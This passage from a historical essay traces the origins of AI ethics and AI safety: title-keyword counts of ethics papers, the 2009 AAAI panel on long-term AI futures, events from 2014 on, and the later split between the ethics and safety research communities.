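Harris's keyword searches show that writers in a neighbouring field, the moral consideration of artificial beings, later drew on all three groups. Of 270 publications in that field, 70 contain "machine ethics", 38 contain "roboethics", 71 mention Bostrom and 35 mention Yudkowsky. Many of these publications appeared after 2009, so the totals are better evidence of what later authors read than of what the three groups read at the time. They also do not show how many publications used more than one group's work.

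### Counting titles

The 2018 survey *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* gives some idea of how far these subjects reached other researchers. It covers 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals between 1981 and 2017. The researchers searched the titles for 28 terms, including "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "security", "law" and "unemployment", and removed by hand the matches that had nothing to do with ethics. Adding up their yearly figures gives roughly these totals:

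| Where the papers appeared | Matches, 2000–2009 | Matches, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI conferences | 21 | 88 |
| Two robotics conferences | 31 | 9 |
| Two AI journals | 14 | 9 |
| *Communications of the ACM* and *Computer* | 25 | 31 |
| *ACM Transactions* journals | 48 | 143 |

Matches at the AI conferences rose from about two a year to 11, but much of this rise came from the conferences' growth. AAAI's conference had six matches in 2008 and 12 in 2016, which was about 17 per thousand papers in both years. Interest became steadier, though. AAAI had no matches in 2000, 2005 or 2007, but at least two in every year from 2010.

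The fall in robotics is surprising, because roboethics was supposed to be spreading. But the numbers are small, and a title about privacy or security may have nothing to do with roboethics. Some of the matches are also doubtful. The survey's remaining group, IEEE journals on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems, averaged almost one match for every three titles in 1992. That seems too high for ethics in those fields, so the manual check probably missed some technical uses of the words.

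The researchers tested whether searching only titles was biased against ethics. When one of their ethics terms appeared in an abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for ordinary technical terms. Counting titles should therefore understate ethics slightly less than it understates other subjects. Even broad search terms produced only 21 matches across ten years of four leading AI conferences, which suggests the three groups had little effect on the main programmes.

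### The AAAI panel

The most important response from mainstream AI came in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI gave "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms" as a reason for studying the subject, and asked whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to limit what autonomous systems do. It also wanted the panel to consider the possibility that machines would equal or surpass human intelligence.

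Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members were well-known AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni, who had tried to turn part of Asimov's First Law into a constraint on software. They worked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where geneticists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975.

The choice of place was partly symbolic, but Horvitz and Selman (2009) pointed out in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, how different the two situations were. The geneticists had been dealing with a sudden new power and had paused some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers were often disappointed by their own field's progress. Some panel members believed that the people who saw the matter as urgent were non-experts. Horvitz and Selman gave Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and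 a forthcoming film of the same name as examples.

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Members of the subgroup on these subjects suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". They still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which would make it easier to judge how likely each was.

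Another subgroup, which looked at nearer-term problems, recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly to people, and on defences against malicious software that learns about its victims. The third subgroup discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes unexpected damage, and what happens to people when machines appear to care about them. It wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to help.

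The panel's scepticism deserves some weight, since its members knew better than almost anyone what AI could do in 2009. But the interim report gives their conclusion without their reasoning. Horvitz and Selman wrote of sharing with the public the "rationale" for scientists' comfort, but did not explain it. Readers cannot tell whether the members thought each round of self-improvement would add less than the one before, or simply thought the question too remote.

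Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their machine ethics blog, that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at the meeting, although AAAI had held that community's symposium only four years earlier. The people best known for machine ethics were therefore absent when the panel reviewed attempts to build something like Asimov's Laws into machines.

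AAAI's panel therefore counts as recognition of the questions more than of the groups that had been asking them. This recognition was public, as IJCAI (2009), one of the main international AI conferences, gave the panel an hour in its programme on 15 July. AI researchers in 1999 would probably have been surprised to hear that their leading association would soon study the loss of control over machines.

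### The case for a later beginning

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman wrote that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. About five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He thought the main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. Earlier planning and reasoning methods had relied on people to supply a description of the world, but now a program could produce one from a camera or a microphone.

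This change is one reason to date AI ethics from the mid-2010s. Bo and colleagues hold that both AI safety and AI ethics took shape substantially from then on, as organisations put AI systems to practical use. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists many of the events that support this date:

- In December 2014 researchers started a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.
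- In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed.
- In July 2015 a letter on autonomous weapons appeared, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it.
- In 2016 researchers founded the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Algorithmic Justice League, and technology companies helped to form the Partnership on AI.
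- In January 2017 another meeting at Asilomar produced a set of AI principles, and more than a dozen other sets followed.

Funding also grew. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, about 50 times what the Singularity Institute's appeal had raised nine years earlier. Governments became interested too, and AI researchers contributed to more than 30 national and international strategies. By the five tests, this was a much stronger movement than anything in the 2000s, although signing a letter shows far less commitment than a career or a grant.

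People who see continuity can point to some of the same people, institutions and ideas. In 2014, Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host a hundred-year study of AI, with a report every five years. In his founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study directly to the AAAI panel. The Future of Humanity Institute and the former Singularity Institute were still working, and Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments remained central to AI safety. Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" had also reached the mainstream. Selman recommends "Friendly AI by design" in his slides and credits the phrase to Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Belfield notes that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which formally began in 2013, had roots going back to at least 2004.

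The evidence for a fresh start is strongest on bias. The AAAI panel's interim report covers privacy, crime, liability and false emotion, but not systems that treat some groups worse than others. Horvitz's memo has 18 headings for future study, including privacy, democracy, law, ethics and war, but none on discrimination. Two or three years later, discrimination was one of the best-known problems in the field. Reporters had published evidence of racial bias in software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and Google's photo service had labelled black people as gorillas.

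People with different training took up this subject. Roytburg and Miller trace present-day AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Most of the researchers are also new to the field. The 93 experts Bo and colleagues surveyed for their 2026 study had worked in the area for an average of 4.4 years, so few could have been at Sanremo or the first Singularity Summit.

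On this evidence, AI safety began in the early 2000s in a fairly direct sense. It is much less clear that AI ethics in its narrower modern meaning began then, since it owes more to the study of deployed algorithms than to roboethics or machine ethics. The early groups also did not bring about the expansion alone. According to Selman, researchers changed their minds because the technology improved. The early groups had arguments and institutes ready when that happened.

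### From near and long term to ethics and safety

The early groups divided their questions by time. EURON's contributors kept to the next ten years, the institutes looked decades ahead, and the AAAI panel gave near-term and long-term questions to different subgroups. Many writers later called AI ethics near-term and AI safety long-term. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues for dropping these labels because many experts now think the most powerful systems may arrive within a few years.

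Only the safety side descends directly from one of the early groups, so the second division does not seem to have grown out of the first. The two also differed in tone. The separation in the 2000s was mostly a division of labour, and EURON's contributors postponed questions about conscious robots without accusing anyone who asked them of doing harm.

Today the ethics and safety camps compete for attention and money. Roytburg and Miller describe the "distraction" argument that speculation about human extinction takes resources away from people AI is already hurting. Engineers, in turn, complain that demands for justice are often too vague to build into a system. Häggström finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, but he says he sympathises with the safety camp.

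The distraction argument is older than the dispute. In 2009, the AAAI panel suggested that people should think less about radical outcomes and more about nearer problems. The computer scientists who suggested this thought the radical outcomes were unlikely, and they were not speaking for the victims of existing systems. Two groups can evidently arrive at a similar argument without one learning it from the other.

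The argument assumes that attention is limited. Suppose there are 100 units of it, with 60 for ethics and 40 for safety. If safety gains 20 and the total stays the same, ethics falls to 40. But if the publicity raises the total to 130, ethics can rise to 70 while safety still gains 20. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that support the second possibility. In one, ethics appeared to gain attention after the 2023 open letters about extinction, but so much else happened that year that the study can't show the letters were the cause.

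Recent measurements confirm that the two sides work apart. Roytburg and Miller put the share of collaborations within one side of their author network at 83.1%. Their percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one across the divide, which gives the 83.1%. This calculation leaves out authors whose papers contained terms from both fields, who made up 51% of the network. Many of them may have used the other side's vocabulary only once or twice, but the gap is probably less complete than 83.1% suggests.

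*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how papers on each side treat the other. It classes 95.4% of them as disengaged, meaning they avoid the points in dispute. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 coexist with the other side without really answering it, 59 try to bring the two sides together, and 32 attack the other side. Disengagement does not necessarily mean hostility, since a paper about bias in lending has little reason to discuss superintelligence. The small number of attacks suggests that the two sides quarrel much more in public debate than in research papers.

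Neither study can show whether the separation began in the 2000s. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, and tracing it back to that decade would mean following authors and citations from about 2004. Bo and colleagues' survey suggests academic training as another possible cause. Technical researchers in their sample collaborated less across disciplines than the others and tended to place less value on research with human subjects. In 2009 the people discussing near-term and long-term questions at Asilomar were nearly all computer scientists, so they could disagree about the future without disagreeing about what counts as evidence.
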